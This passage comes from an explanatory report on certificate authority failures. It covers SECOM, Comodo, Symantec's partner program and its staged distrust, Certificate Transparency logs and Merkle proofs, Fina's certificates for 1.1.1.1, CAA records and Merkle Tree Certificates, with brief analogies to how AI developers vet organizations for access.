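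But the same sequence could have let in a company that nobody had vetted. SECOM had checked the two certificates that the new signature linked but not those already beneath them, and Google relied on SECOM's description. SECOM now accepts that a CA must review each such signature as "a change to the complete trust graph". It has added that check to its procedures and now requires evidence of the root program's approval before signing. Google has also encouraged SECOM to consider running the intermediates itself on its partners' behalf, so that outsiders would no longer hold signing keys.

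SECOM's list of related incidents includes five intermediate certificates that it signed for another company, Cybertrust Japan, without Apple's prior approval. Both incidents show why a root program needs to check for itself which companies it trusts indirectly whenever a signature connects two existing parts of the system. An AI developer could make SECOM's mistake by moving an approved organization to a higher tier without first checking which customers and products already use its access.

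## Symantec, 2010–2018: identity checks passed to partners

Comodo, one of the largest CAs of its time, let the companies that resold its certificates check whether a buyer controlled a website name. In 2008 Eddy Nigg discovered that one reseller, Certstar, did no such checks, and he got a certificate for www.mozilla.com through it. Comodo continued to let resellers do the checks. On March 15, 2011, an attacker broke into another partner and used its account to order nine certificates, which Comodo's system issued within about two hours. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) lists the names, including Google's home page, Gmail, Skype, Microsoft's login page, Mozilla's add-ons site and Yahoo's login page, which was on three of the certificates.

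Comodo caught the orders almost at once through an internal check and revoked the certificates. It then took domain checks back from its resellers. On March 26 someone got into another reseller's account, but Comodo (2011) reported that its new controls had kept the intruder from obtaining a certificate.

Other CAs, including Symantec, kept delegating the check, and the CA/Browser Forum did not forbid this until August 2017. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* lists the delegation among the reasons browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec.

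### Symantec's own test certificates

Symantec, an American security company, began selling certificates in 2010, when it bought VeriSign's certificate division. Its certificate brands included VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL.

Symantec's first scandal involved its own employees, who had made a test certificate for google.com that Google never ordered. Google found it in 2015 while monitoring the Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec reported 23 such certificates, covering five organizations, but *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reported that Google found several more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered.

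The industry's rules allowed certificates for unregistered names until April 2014, and Symantec failed to stop issuing them when the rules changed. The other test certificates had worse causes. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failures with its replies, some testers could use old tools to order certificates that nobody reviewed, and the staff who checked identities skipped steps when a colleague made the request. Symantec fired three employees but maintained that the test certificates had never left its control. Mozilla doubted this because one for www.google.com had reached the public logs.

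Google's main response was to require Symantec to log every new certificate publicly from June 1, 2016, or risk warnings in Chrome. It also ordered an outside audit. Symantec retrained its testers and identity checkers, but not the partner firms that issued certificates in its name. Symantec later explained that the partners had no access to the testing tool at fault. This was a poor excuse, because the company also insisted that the 2015 problem involved more than one tool.

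### Four partners issuing under Symantec's name

Symantec had four registration authorities (RAs) for website certificates: CrossCert in South Korea, and Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur in Latin America. All four relationships predated the VeriSign purchase. In *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017), a Symantec manager justified the program by citing the need for local language skills, knowledge of local business and a physical presence. Trained staff at a partner could handle an order from checking the customer to issuing the certificate without anyone at Symantec looking at it.

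Symantec's software still enforced technical limits that its partners could not override. It set the serial number, certificate type and signature method, and it rejected orders with weak keys or excessive lifetimes.

Partners could override a second check, which searched each order for risky words such as "test" or the name of a famous brand. The filter would stop an order for www.flatestimate.com because it contains the letters "test", so Symantec let partners clear a flag after a closer look, and staff cleared most of them. But nobody at Symantec reviewed the records of who had cleared which flags, so a partner that cleared them carelessly looked the same as one that checked each order properly.

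The partners' certificates also carried no mark showing which firm had approved them. All four firms issued certificates under intermediates that Symantec also used. When asked, Symantec (2017) said a program could not tell from a certificate whether CrossCert had approved it. The best clue was the country code for South Korea, but Symantec handled some Korean orders directly, and CrossCert had broken its own published rules by approving certificates with other countries' codes. Mozilla noted that no policy required a mark.

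This made the problem harder to contain than TURKTRUST's, where browsers had only two mistakenly issued intermediates to block. If CrossCert had used its own intermediate, browsers could have blocked that too. Because it didn't, they would have needed Symantec to tell them which certificates came from CrossCert. An AI developer would have the same problem if an approved organization sent all its customers' requests through a single account.

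### What Andrew Ayer found in the logs

Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, searched the public logs in January 2017 for certificates whose details contained "test" or "example". On January 19 he reported roughly 270 suspicious ones from several CAs.

Ayer's evidence against Symantec, which Wilson copied into the Mozilla bug report *Symantec*, began with four certificates for example.com. ICANN, which owns that name, confirmed to Ayer that it had not authorized them. Others covered test.com and test1.com through test11.com, names that mostly belonged to unrelated owners who were unlikely to have ordered a certificate together. Many more named an organization called "test" in the city of "test", South Korea. Crosscert was probably responsible, since three of the example.com certificates gave "Crosscert" as the organization and another certificate covered every name under crosscert.com.

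Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert and cut off the firm's access the same day. The next morning, Symantec revoked the 31 that had not already expired or been revoked.

Symantec (2017), the company's first report, explains that CrossCert had, without asking Symantec, started a service that let customers try out a certificate before buying one. It entered "test" as the organization so that these certificates were easy to find and cancel. Twelve of the 127 certificates were for CrossCert's own testing. Symantec's filter flagged the orders containing "test", but CrossCert's managers overrode it each time. Three of the example.com orders did not contain that word, so the filter let them through.

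The certificates were discovered mainly because of the logs. Of the 127 certificates, 106 dated from July 2016 or later, after Google's logging requirement had taken effect. Symantec had all the same information and more, including records of every cleared flag, but an outsider found the certificates first.

### 127 certificates or 30,000

On March 23, 2017, Google announced that it no longer had confidence in Symantec's issuing practices. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces the statement, in which Google said the number of certificates in question had grown from 127 to "at least 30,000". Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Symantec Responds To Google Distrusting Its Certificates*, and told customers that it had misissued only 127 certificates and that no consumers had been harmed.

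Both numbers came from Symantec. The smaller one is the number of certificates that Symantec had confirmed were wrong. Google used the larger one, which counts certificates that nobody could vouch for. It is roughly the number of certificates from all four partners that were still in use. In its third set of answers to Mozilla's questions, Symantec put these at about 11,600 from CrossCert and about 20,000 from the other three firms.

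Nobody could vouch for CrossCert's certificates because its records were incomplete. When Symantec examined a sample, it found the firm's record keeping "materially deficient". For some certificates, CrossCert had not fully recorded the phone calls it was supposed to make to confirm an order. Most of its certificates were probably sound, since ordinary companies had ordered them for their own sites. But a certificate doesn't show whether anyone checked the buyer, so the only way to find out was to do the check again.

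Symantec revalidated every active CrossCert certificate as if it were a new order, and had to hire Korean speakers to do it. For the other three partners it planned a lighter review. Software would check whether each certificate was installed on its website, and staff would review the archived paperwork. Mozilla objected that the paperwork came from the partners, whose own audits cast doubt on it.

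Symantec had a fair point about the other three firms. It had found no systemic problem in their work, and Google offered no example of a bad certificate from any of them. Google's wording implied that all 30,000 certificates were misissued, which went beyond the evidence. Mozilla more carefully separated the 127 confirmed cases from the potential ones.

Industry rules require a CA to revoke a certificate, normally within 24 hours, once it learns that it issued the certificate without following the requirements. Symantec could not leave the certificates in place while it investigated. It replied that mass revocation would disrupt customers and should be reserved for cases with clear security risks. In the thread that Medin started, Sleevi asked whether Symantec believed it could ignore requirements it disagreed with. Markham, who was handling the case for Mozilla, singled out that question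 as one he wanted answered.

Unlike DigiNotar, Symantec could list every certificate and offered links to them in the public logs, but it lacked evidence of the identity checks behind them.

### How the audits failed

Symantec relied only on its partners' audit reports to find out whether they checked customers properly. It gave partners software, manuals, training and a yearly exam, but it never tested a sample of their orders. The rules normally required a CA to review a sample of certificates itself, but Symantec maintained that a partner's annual audit made this unnecessary.

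The audits followed WebTrust, a scheme run by accounting bodies in the United States and Canada, which license firms to perform the audits. The audited company's management writes a statement that the company complies, and the auditor tests that statement. WebTrust has one set of criteria for running a CA in general and another for the Baseline Requirements, and a company that issues website certificates needs audits against both.

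Ernst & Young's Korean office audited CrossCert against both sets for the year to June 2016, tested 25 certificates and reported no problems. CrossCert could issue from five of Symantec's intermediates, but the audit report listed only three. Ernst & Young first told Symantec that CrossCert had not disclosed them all, then said that it had, but had cut the audit's scope to save money. Symantec had not set the scope, and it did not notice the mismatch until Ayer's report led it to check.

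Even a full audit of that year would have missed the 127 certificates because, as Symantec pointed out in its defense, CrossCert had issued all of them before June 2012 or after June 2016. That defense is weaker for the poor records, which a closer look at CrossCert's files might have revealed.

Ernst & Young's Brazilian office audited Certisign. Its letter gave different audit periods in its introduction and conclusion, and Symantec had to ask several times for a correction. The corrected letter showed that the auditor had used an outdated version of the criteria. Symantec stopped accepting audits from both offices. Certisur's audits covered only the general criteria, even after Baseline Requirements audits became compulsory, so no audit had tested whether it followed the rules for website certificates.

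The fourth case was different because the auditor did its job. Before 2016, Certsuperior had used an auditor without a WebTrust license. Then Deloitte examined the firm and found that its published practices were illegible, that people without the proper role could reach validation requests, and that staff with no technical skill ran its security scans. Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the problems and accepted a second Deloitte report saying they were fixed. Symantec did not recheck the certificates that Certsuperior had approved in the meantime or tell Mozilla about the problems.

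A partner's bad audit did not count against Symantec's own, so Symantec's 2016 audit reports contained no criticism of the partner program. The 2015 reports had listed serious problems, including employees who could issue certificates without authorization and a failure to review system logs. Mozilla did not object when it received those reports, and it later accepted that it could not fairly punish Symantec for those findings alone.

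The company under audit pays the auditor. Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* argues that an auditor who presses a client for more detail risks losing the work, while missed problems harm web users, who have no say in the audit. It also says that accountants are trained to confirm that a company follows its written procedures, whereas security testers look for weaknesses. The reduced scope of CrossCert's audit fits the concern about auditors not pressing clients. Deloitte's report on Certsuperior shows that a paid auditor can still be blunt, but someone has to act on the findings.

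The attestations that AI developers accept from organizations seeking elevated access are weaker still, since they involve no auditor at all.

### The case against the whole company

Symantec closed the partner program within weeks, and Mozilla called the response swift and comprehensive. But the partners were only part of the problem. In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*, Markham (2017) rated six issues as major. Leaving aside the test certificates of 2015, three of the six involved neither CrossCert nor the other partners' audits.

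In one case, the bank UniCredit held an unrestricted intermediate certificate from Symantec. For months in 2016 it issued certificates that broke the rules, and it never produced a proper audit. Symantec eventually told it to stop, but revoked the intermediate only after UniCredit issued another certificate.

Another failure resembled SECOM's later mistake. From 2009, a certificate signed by Symantec made browsers accept certificates from all the agencies and contractors in the US government's internal certificate system, including several CAs that had no audits. Eric Mill, an outside researcher, raised the matter in February 2016. IdenTrust, another CA with a similar link, revoked its certificate within weeks, but Symantec let its own run until it expired in July.

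Google also complained that Symantec had known of problems at its partners without disclosing them, and that each round of questions had revealed a larger problem than the last. This mattered a lot because Sleevi had made nearly the same complaint about the test certificates two years earlier.

### The staged removal

Browsers had dropped DigiNotar within days, but Symantec was far larger. Google estimated that Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015. Its certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox's usage data, although busy sites inflated that figure. Google argued that if all Symantec certificates failed at once, users would see so many errors that they would learn to ignore security warnings.

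Google's first proposal, in March 2017, would have let Symantec stay in business on worse terms. Chrome would gradually reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. Websites would have to replace their older Symantec certificates in stages, after fresh checks, and new ones could last at most nine months. Chrome would also stop showing the certificates' Extended Validation status for at least a year.

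Symantec answered on April 26 with its own plan, which Medin posted in Markham's thread. Symantec offered outside audits of all its Extended Validation certificates and all certificates its partners had approved, a full audit every quarter, and three-month certificates for customers who wanted them. It warned that many large customers did not know everywhere their certificates were in use. It said some had built devices and phone apps that accepted only Symantec's certificates, so a change would mean rewriting the software. According to Symantec, these customers rarely spoke up in public because their employers did not let them discuss security.

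The difficulty was real, but more audits were a weak answer because earlier audits had missed the problem. One participant in the thread made this objection and suggested that Symantec start again with new roots while its old ones lost trust on a fixed schedule. The plan that Google and Mozilla settled on in July was similar. An independent company would take over issuing certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems, and browsers would stop trusting the old systems completely.

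Symantec chose DigiCert, another CA, for the job. It then decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding, as Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced in September. The sale left Symantec without a CA, though the plan it had resisted would have let it keep running one. DigiCert was to take over issuance by December 1.

The removal itself went in stages, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out for Chrome. Firefox followed almost the same path.

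| Release | Symantec certificates it stopped accepting |
|---|---|
| Chrome 65, early 2018 | Those the old systems issued after December 1, 2017 |
| Chrome 66, April 2018 | Those issued before June 1, 2016 |
| Firefox 60, May 2018 | Those issued before June 1, 2016 |
| Chrome 70, October 2018 | All those from the old systems |
| Firefox 64, late 2018 | All those from the old systems |

The June 1, 2016, cutoff comes from the logging rule that Google imposed after the first scandal. Outsiders could inspect the certificates Symantec had issued since then, so the older ones were riskier and browsers dropped them first. Google originally aimed to start dropping the older certificates in August 2017, and Mozilla wanted to do so that December. Google settled on April 2018, partly because many companies freeze changes to their websites over the winter holidays.

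Chrome continued to trust a few intermediates under Symantec's roots that other companies ran and had audited separately. By April 2017, Apple and Google were the only outside companies left in Symantec's program for such intermediates.

The first large stage caused little trouble. SecurityWeek reported Mozilla's estimate that Firefox 60 affected fewer than 0.15% of websites. The last stage was harder because, in the summer of 2018, about 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that would soon fail. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* suggested that some owners had missed DigiCert's warnings and others were waiting for the deadline. Mozilla moved the change from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64, and Google made it for a small share of Chrome 70 users first, then for everyone over several weeks. By then 21 months had passed since Ayer's report.

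## Certificate Transparency: public logs of certificates

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates CAs sign, so that anyone can look for ones that should not exist. Chrome's key pinning had exposed the forged Google certificates, but an ordinary bank had no such protection and no way to learn which CAs had signed certificates in its name. The logs let every website owner find out, and an outsider used them to find CrossCert's test certificates.

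According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the DigiNotar break-in prompted the development of Certificate Transparency (CT). Three Google engineers published the design two years later in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). They wanted a log to make it impossible to use a bad certificate in secret, though they did not expect it to stop a CA from signing one.

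### Log, submitter, monitor and browser

A log is a server that stores certificates in order, never deletes any, and lets anyone download them. The CA usually submits the certificates, though anyone can. A monitor downloads every new entry and looks for certificates of interest, such as those that name the website of the monitor's owner. The browser enforces the system by refusing certificates that arrive without evidence of logging.

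One organization can do several of these jobs. Google makes a browser and runs logs. Let's Encrypt is a CA that has run logs since 2019. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, runs logs and a monitor.

The log's software checks only that a certificate's signatures lead to a root certificate on the log's list, which keeps out spam. It then stores the whole chain of certificates so that the responsible CA cannot avoid blame. The log's operator does not judge whether a certificate is legitimate. Only a domain name's owner knows whether it requested the certificate, so the system depends on owners, or services working for them, to read the logs.

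### From submission to signed timestamp

Before a CA issues a certificate for example.com, it prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs the precertificate and submits it to several logs, along with the intermediate certificates that link it to a root.

Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which contains the log's identity, the time, and a signature covering the certificate's contents. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website's owner. The precertificate is necessary because nobody can add anything to a certificate after the CA signs it. The owner installs the certificate as usual and may never know it was logged.

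When a visitor connects, the browser checks each timestamp's signature against its own list of approved logs and their public keys, without contacting the logs.

Laurie and colleagues treat wrongly signing a precertificate as seriously as wrongly issuing the final certificate. A CA that signs a precertificate for a name it has no right to certify therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it never issued the final certificate.

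The timestamp commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. A bad certificate could therefore work in browsers for a short time before any monitor could see it. Because the log, not the CA, sets the timestamp, browsers can use it to apply a cut-off date when they stop trusting a CA, without the worry about backdating that Mozilla had with CNNIC.

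### A tree of eight certificates, worked by hand

If a log were just a long list, its operator could delete an entry, and others could notice only by keeping a full copy and comparing. A Merkle tree makes this check much less work. It uses a hash function, SHA-256, which turns any input into a 32-byte value. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different value, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same value.

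Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The software hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighboring values together in pairs until one value is left. That value is the root of the tree, which is different from a CA's root certificate.

```
                       root
                /               \
          h1234                   h5678
         /     \                 /     \
      h12       h34           h56       h78
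     /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
   h1     h2 h3     h4     h5     h6 h7     h8
```

For example, h12 is the hash of h1 followed by h2, and h1234 is the hash of h12 followed by h34. Before hashing, the software puts one byte in front of each certificate and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as a certificate. The log signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. This signed tree head commits the operator to all eight certificates, because changing any one of them would change every hash above it, including the root.

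An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. To prove that the sixth certificate is there, the log supplies three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The person checking does the rest:

1. Hash the certificate to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log. The proof is 96 bytes, and the checker doesn't need the other seven certificates.

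A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log had six certificates, so the root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Now the log has eight certificates and supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor hashes h1234 with h56 and should get the old root. Then it hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with the result, and should get the new root. If both match, the first six certificates are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had deleted the third certificate in the meantime, h1234 would be different, and no single value of h1234 could produce both roots.

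Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of a billion certificates, the proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, since 2 to the power of 30 is about 1.07 billion. A consistency proof for a log of that size contains at most 31 hashes. The bottom row of the tree alone would take up 32 gigabytes.

These proofs also make the log operator's promise enforceable. Anyone who holds a timestamp can request an inclusion proof once the merge delay has passed. If the log cannot produce one, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke its promise, and the operator cannot deny having signed it.

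### Why CAs log their certificates

Mozilla's rule on disclosing intermediate certificates relied on CAs to report them, and CNNIC didn't. Logging relies on a simpler incentive. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* does not treat an unlogged certificate as a violation by the CA, but the certificate won't work in Chrome, so customers would soon complain to a CA that skipped logging.

Chrome began requiring logging for all new certificates in April 2018, according to DigiCert (2018). Apple had required it only for Extended Validation certificates. According to The SSL Store's *Apple will require Certificate Transparency starting October 15*, Apple extended the rule to all new certificates on that date, covering apps on its devices as well as Safari. Firefox followed on desktop in February 2025, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on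 desktop platforms*. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that Firefox for Android also requires logging, but dates the desktop rule one version later than Keeler did.

| Browser | In force since | Timestamps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | April 2018 | From two logs for certificates valid up to 180 days, three for longer ones, with at least two different operators |
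| Safari | October 2018 | Two for certificates valid up to 180 days, three for longer ones |
| Firefox on desktop | February 2025 (version 135) | Two |
| Firefox for Android | November 2025 (version 145) | Two |

The current numbers for Safari come from Wikipedia's article *Certificate Transparency* and apply to certificates issued since April 21, 2021, the date in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*. Chrome and Safari also require at least one timestamp inside the certificate to come from a log currently in good standing.

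Chrome stops enforcing the rule if its list of logs is more than 70 days old. New logs open regularly, and an outdated browser would otherwise reject good certificates stamped by logs it did not recognize. But the exception removes the protection from people whose browsers have gone longest without an update.

CAs also get the rules wrong. In a thread that began with a certificate that failed Apple's rule (Barks (2025), *Why didn’t apple trust Wyvern2027h1 and sphinx2027h1 ctlog?*), Rob Stradling wrote that several CAs were choosing the wrong logs, and he released a tool that checks a certificate's timestamps against the browsers' rules. Apple runs its own approval program for logs, and CAs must wait at least 74 days after a new log is accepted before they can rely on it. Choosing the wrong logs inconveniences a website's visitors, but it does not let an unlogged certificate through.

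### How well monitoring works

Browsers can force CAs to publish certificates, but they cannot make anyone read the logs. In 2019 Bingyu Li and colleagues compared five public monitoring services, using the certificates of 6,000 popular websites. None guaranteed a complete list of a domain's certificates, and for some domains even all five together probably missed some. The researchers also judged the logs too large for ordinary domain owners to process themselves. The services may have improved since then, but the study gives reason not to treat an empty search result as proof that no bad certificate exists.

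The Fina case is a good test of Certificate Transparency because the victim, Cloudflare, knew the system as well as anyone. Incomplete data did not cause the monitoring failure.

### Fina and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

Fina is a Croatian financial agency that also runs a CA. Between February 2024 and August 2025, it signed twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at that address, a service that millions of devices use to look up website names. A device must reach its resolver before it can look up any name, so the resolver's certificate has to include the numeric address.

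An attacker with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated the resolver, but only by intercepting traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default and an EU list of trust service providers included it, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not trust it by default. Cloudflare found no sign of an attack, though it admitted that it would probably not see interception close to the user. Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates were internal tests, that the private keys never left its systems and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this.

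All twelve certificates were in the public logs, the first for more than 18 months before anyone reported a problem. Someone posted about them on the technology forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its program for outside security researchers, and its staff mishandled both. On September 3, Zhang told Mozilla's public mailing list about three certificates that were still valid (*Incident Report*, 2025). Cloudflare saw the public reports that day and began investigating.

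Cloudflare gave three reasons why its alerts had failed. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named an IP address instead of a domain. Even with those alerts, Cloudflare issues so many certificates that its staff could not review them by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains. A small company with one website and two certificates a year would have had an easier job, because a third certificate would stand out.

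Microsoft blocked the certificates on the day Cloudflare contacted it, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. One of those three had been valid for 103 days. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, so its staff were regularly handling these certificates without noticing a problem with the address.

Once people started looking, they quickly found more mis-issued certificates. Christopher Kunz noticed one for 2.2.2.2, Oracle's address. Another participant on the mailing list searched a public database of certificates and found Fina certificates for private network addresses, which no CA may certify, and for names containing spaces. Perincic's *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Fina's own report, counted only thirteen, twelve for Cloudflare's address and one for Oracle's, until other participants asked about the rest.

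Fina's published rules had allowed test certificates on its live system since June 2019, and yearly audits had not ended the practice. Its internal checks sampled only customers' certificates. It also issued certificates without software to catch technical errors, because it had failed to set that software up. By February 2026, a new auditor had completed a full audit, and Fina had changed its rules and added the software. Symantec's troubles had also begun with carelessly issued test certificates, ten years earlier.

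Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most DNS software doesn't check for timestamps from the logs, so it could also have accepted a certificate that was never logged. Fina later disclosed that it doesn't log one type of certificate, used for payment services, and that 33 of these were valid at the time.

### CAA records: limiting who may sign

A log cannot prevent misissuance, but a domain owner can make some kinds less likely by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record, a DNS record that limits which CAs may issue certificates for the domain. For example, `example.com. CAA 0 issue "letsencrypt.org"` means that every CA except Let's Encrypt must refuse. The owner can also set a separate rule for certificates that cover every name under the domain, and give an address where CAs can report refused requests.

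A CAA record, which names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for a domain, helps against an attacker who tricks a CA's check on the domain. The attacker has to fool a CA that the owner chose, instead of picking the one with the weakest checks. The record does nothing if the CA's staff bypass the normal process. It also would not have helped Cloudflare, because CAs have to look up these records only for domain names, not for IP addresses.

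A monitor can compare each newly logged certificate with the owner's record and raise an alert when the record doesn't list the issuing CA. This would remove most false alarms for a company that uses only one or two CAs, though not for one that has recently switched CAs.

### Names that owners would rather keep private

Logging publishes every name in a certificate. A company that gets a certificate for a server named after an unannounced product reveals the name to anyone who reads the logs. Attackers can also use the logs to find new or poorly protected servers.

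An early draft of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) had a section on hiding parts of a domain name in the logs, but the finished version doesn't. Hidden names would have been awkward for monitors, which need to read a name to judge whether a certificate is suspicious. Domain owners who want to keep names private can instead get a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under example.com without listing them, or run a private CA for internal systems. A public log of grants of AI access would have the same difficulty, since an approved organization might not want its clients or projects made public.

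### Logs that close or break the rules

Operators sometimes shut down a log, and browser makers remove logs that fail to meet their standards. If certificates depended on a single log, removing it would break every website that relied on it, so browsers require more than one timestamp. Chrome still counts a timestamp that a log issued before closing, as long as the certificate has another from a log in good standing. Operators limit the size of each log by dividing certificates among several logs by expiry date, which is why log names often contain a year.

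The cost of running logs is a bigger worry. The abstract of the Pass the SALT talk *Let's stay encrypted* describes log operators as an already fragile group of volunteers. In the original design, a log must answer many kinds of requests, including calculating proofs on demand, which takes a large database. In the newer design, the Static CT API, the log publishes its tree as ordinary files, which an operator can serve from cheap storage. Monitors download the files and work out the proofs themselves. The log also gives each certificate its position in the tree before it returns the timestamp, so the timestamp is closer to a record of something the log has already done. Chrome accepts logs of either kind, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*.

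### Different views for different people

A dishonest log could keep two versions of its tree, one with a rogue certificate and one without, and show monitors the clean version. Each version would pass every consistency check on its own. The deception would fail only if two people who had seen different versions compared their signed tree heads, because conflicting heads for the same log are cryptographic proof of misconduct.

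Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted everyone who uses the logs to exchange tree heads, but left the method for a later document. In practice, browser makers do much of the checking. Google tests approved logs to confirm that they only grow and look the same to every observer. Requesting an inclusion proof each time the browser sees a certificate would slow the connection and reveal to the log's operator which website the user was visiting. Hardenize (2021), a web security company, reported that Chrome was introducing SCT auditing, a separate check that logs are operating correctly.

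Chrome originally required at least one timestamp from a log that Google ran, so no other log operator could hide a certificate from Google without Google's help. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) ended that rule for certificates issued from April 15, 2022, and instead required timestamps from logs run by two different operators. An attacker would now need both operators to cooperate or would have to break into both. The change made the system less dependent on Google, but it makes auditing the logs more important.

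### Merkle Tree Certificates

The next version of the system removes the separate logging step, although it was designed to solve a different problem. Quantum computers may eventually break the signatures that certificates use today, and the replacements are much larger. According to Let's Encrypt, one of the smaller new signatures takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type now in use. A typical connection carries two public keys and five signatures, two of which are usually log timestamps. With the new signatures and keys, they would total almost 15 kilobytes, up from less than half a kilobyte with the most compact current ones. Cloudflare's research found that a meaningful share of connections fail at that size.

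Engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys are writing the standard for a replacement, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The CA keeps its own public log and adds each certificate to it. It then signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, instead of signing each one separately. The website sends the browser an inclusion proof, like the three hashes for the sixth certificate above.

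The browser needs a trusted root to check the proof against. It usually downloads recent roots in the background, so the website doesn't have to send the signatures on them. If the browser's copy is out of date, the website sends a larger version of the certificate that includes the signatures.

Cloudflare and Chrome are already testing this. At the time of Valenta's *MTC experiment early results*, the trial covered 1,000 websites and half the users of a test version of Chrome. The largest proof was 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, enough for about 65,000 certificates. Valenta expected proofs of 700 to 800 bytes if the whole web adopted the system, still far smaller than one of the new signatures. Each certificate in the trial was backed by a conventional one, so the trial could measure speed and reliability without relying on the new system for security.

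The main gain for Certificate Transparency is that an unlogged certificate can no longer exist. Today, the browser trusts a timestamp, which is a log's promise to include the certificate. Under the new system, the browser checks the inclusion itself. Unmitigated Risk calls this closing a "decade-old compromise". However, the CA now runs the log that records its own certificates, so it would be well placed to show different people different trees. To guard against this, independent organizations called cosigners check that the tree only grows and add their own signatures to its root. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple will require three of these signatures and a certificate lifetime of seven days.

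Most of the rollout is still ahead. Let's Encrypt planned a test service for late 2026 and a full one for 2027. Cloudflare intends to issue its own certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four root programs (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Google invites established log operators to start issuing in the first quarter of 2027, and other CAs can join a new Chrome root program from the third quarter (Google, 2026, *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*).

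Under the new system, a CA can still log a certificate for a name it never checked, so domain owners will still have to watch the logs. Google is exploring having CAs also publish their proof that an applicant controlled the name, in a form anyone could verify later. With published proofs, an outsider could have tested at least the domain checks behind the certificates from Symantec's partners, without waiting for Symantec or its auditors.

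## Distrust: how browsers remove a certificate authority, from WoSign to Entrust

Public logs can expose a bad certificate, but they don't penalize the CA that signed it. That is up to root programs, whose strongest sanction is distrust, a decision to stop accepting the CA's certificates. This happens about once every 15 months, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*.

The usual reasons for removing a CA have changed since DigiNotar. According to David Adrian's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025), a stolen CA key is much less useful to an attacker than it was in 2011, because the major browsers now require certificates to be publicly logged. Most CAs that browsers drop today have repeatedly broken the industry's rules and failed to improve.

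### How a root program decides

Google keeps a CA on Chrome's list only while the CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. It judges value mainly by whether the CA is issuing website certificates, how many of its valid certificates are on the internet, and how much Chrome relies on them. Every CA carries some risk, and its failures add to that risk. Google has no formula for weighing value against risk and acts at its "sole discretion".

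Much of the evidence comes from public incident reports. A CA that breaks a rule must report it on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker, however minor the breach seems. The report must explain what went wrong and what the CA will change, and outsiders can question it there. Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* also lets anyone open a case against a CA. If the CA misses a deadline, such as the one for revoking faulty certificates, it must file a second report about the delay. Nobody, including Google, can excuse a CA from the Baseline Requirements.

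Root programs can also impose sanctions milder than distrust. Browsers blocked two of TURKTRUST's intermediates and kept its roots, Mozilla restricted the French government's CA to French domains, and Google made Symantec log every certificate. Google can also order an extra audit. When it distrusts a CA, it can remove the root at once, which breaks every website that depends on it, or reject only new certificates and accept existing ones until they expire. The second option disrupts websites much less, but it requires a reliable way to tell old certificates from new ones.

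### WoSign's 62 certificates from one Sunday

On August 17, 2016, GitHub's security team told Google that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google and Mozilla investigated in public and found many other problems. WoSign had let applicants add domain names to a certificate without checking that they controlled them. It also considered it acceptable to issue a certificate first, check it the next working day and revoke it if the check failed.

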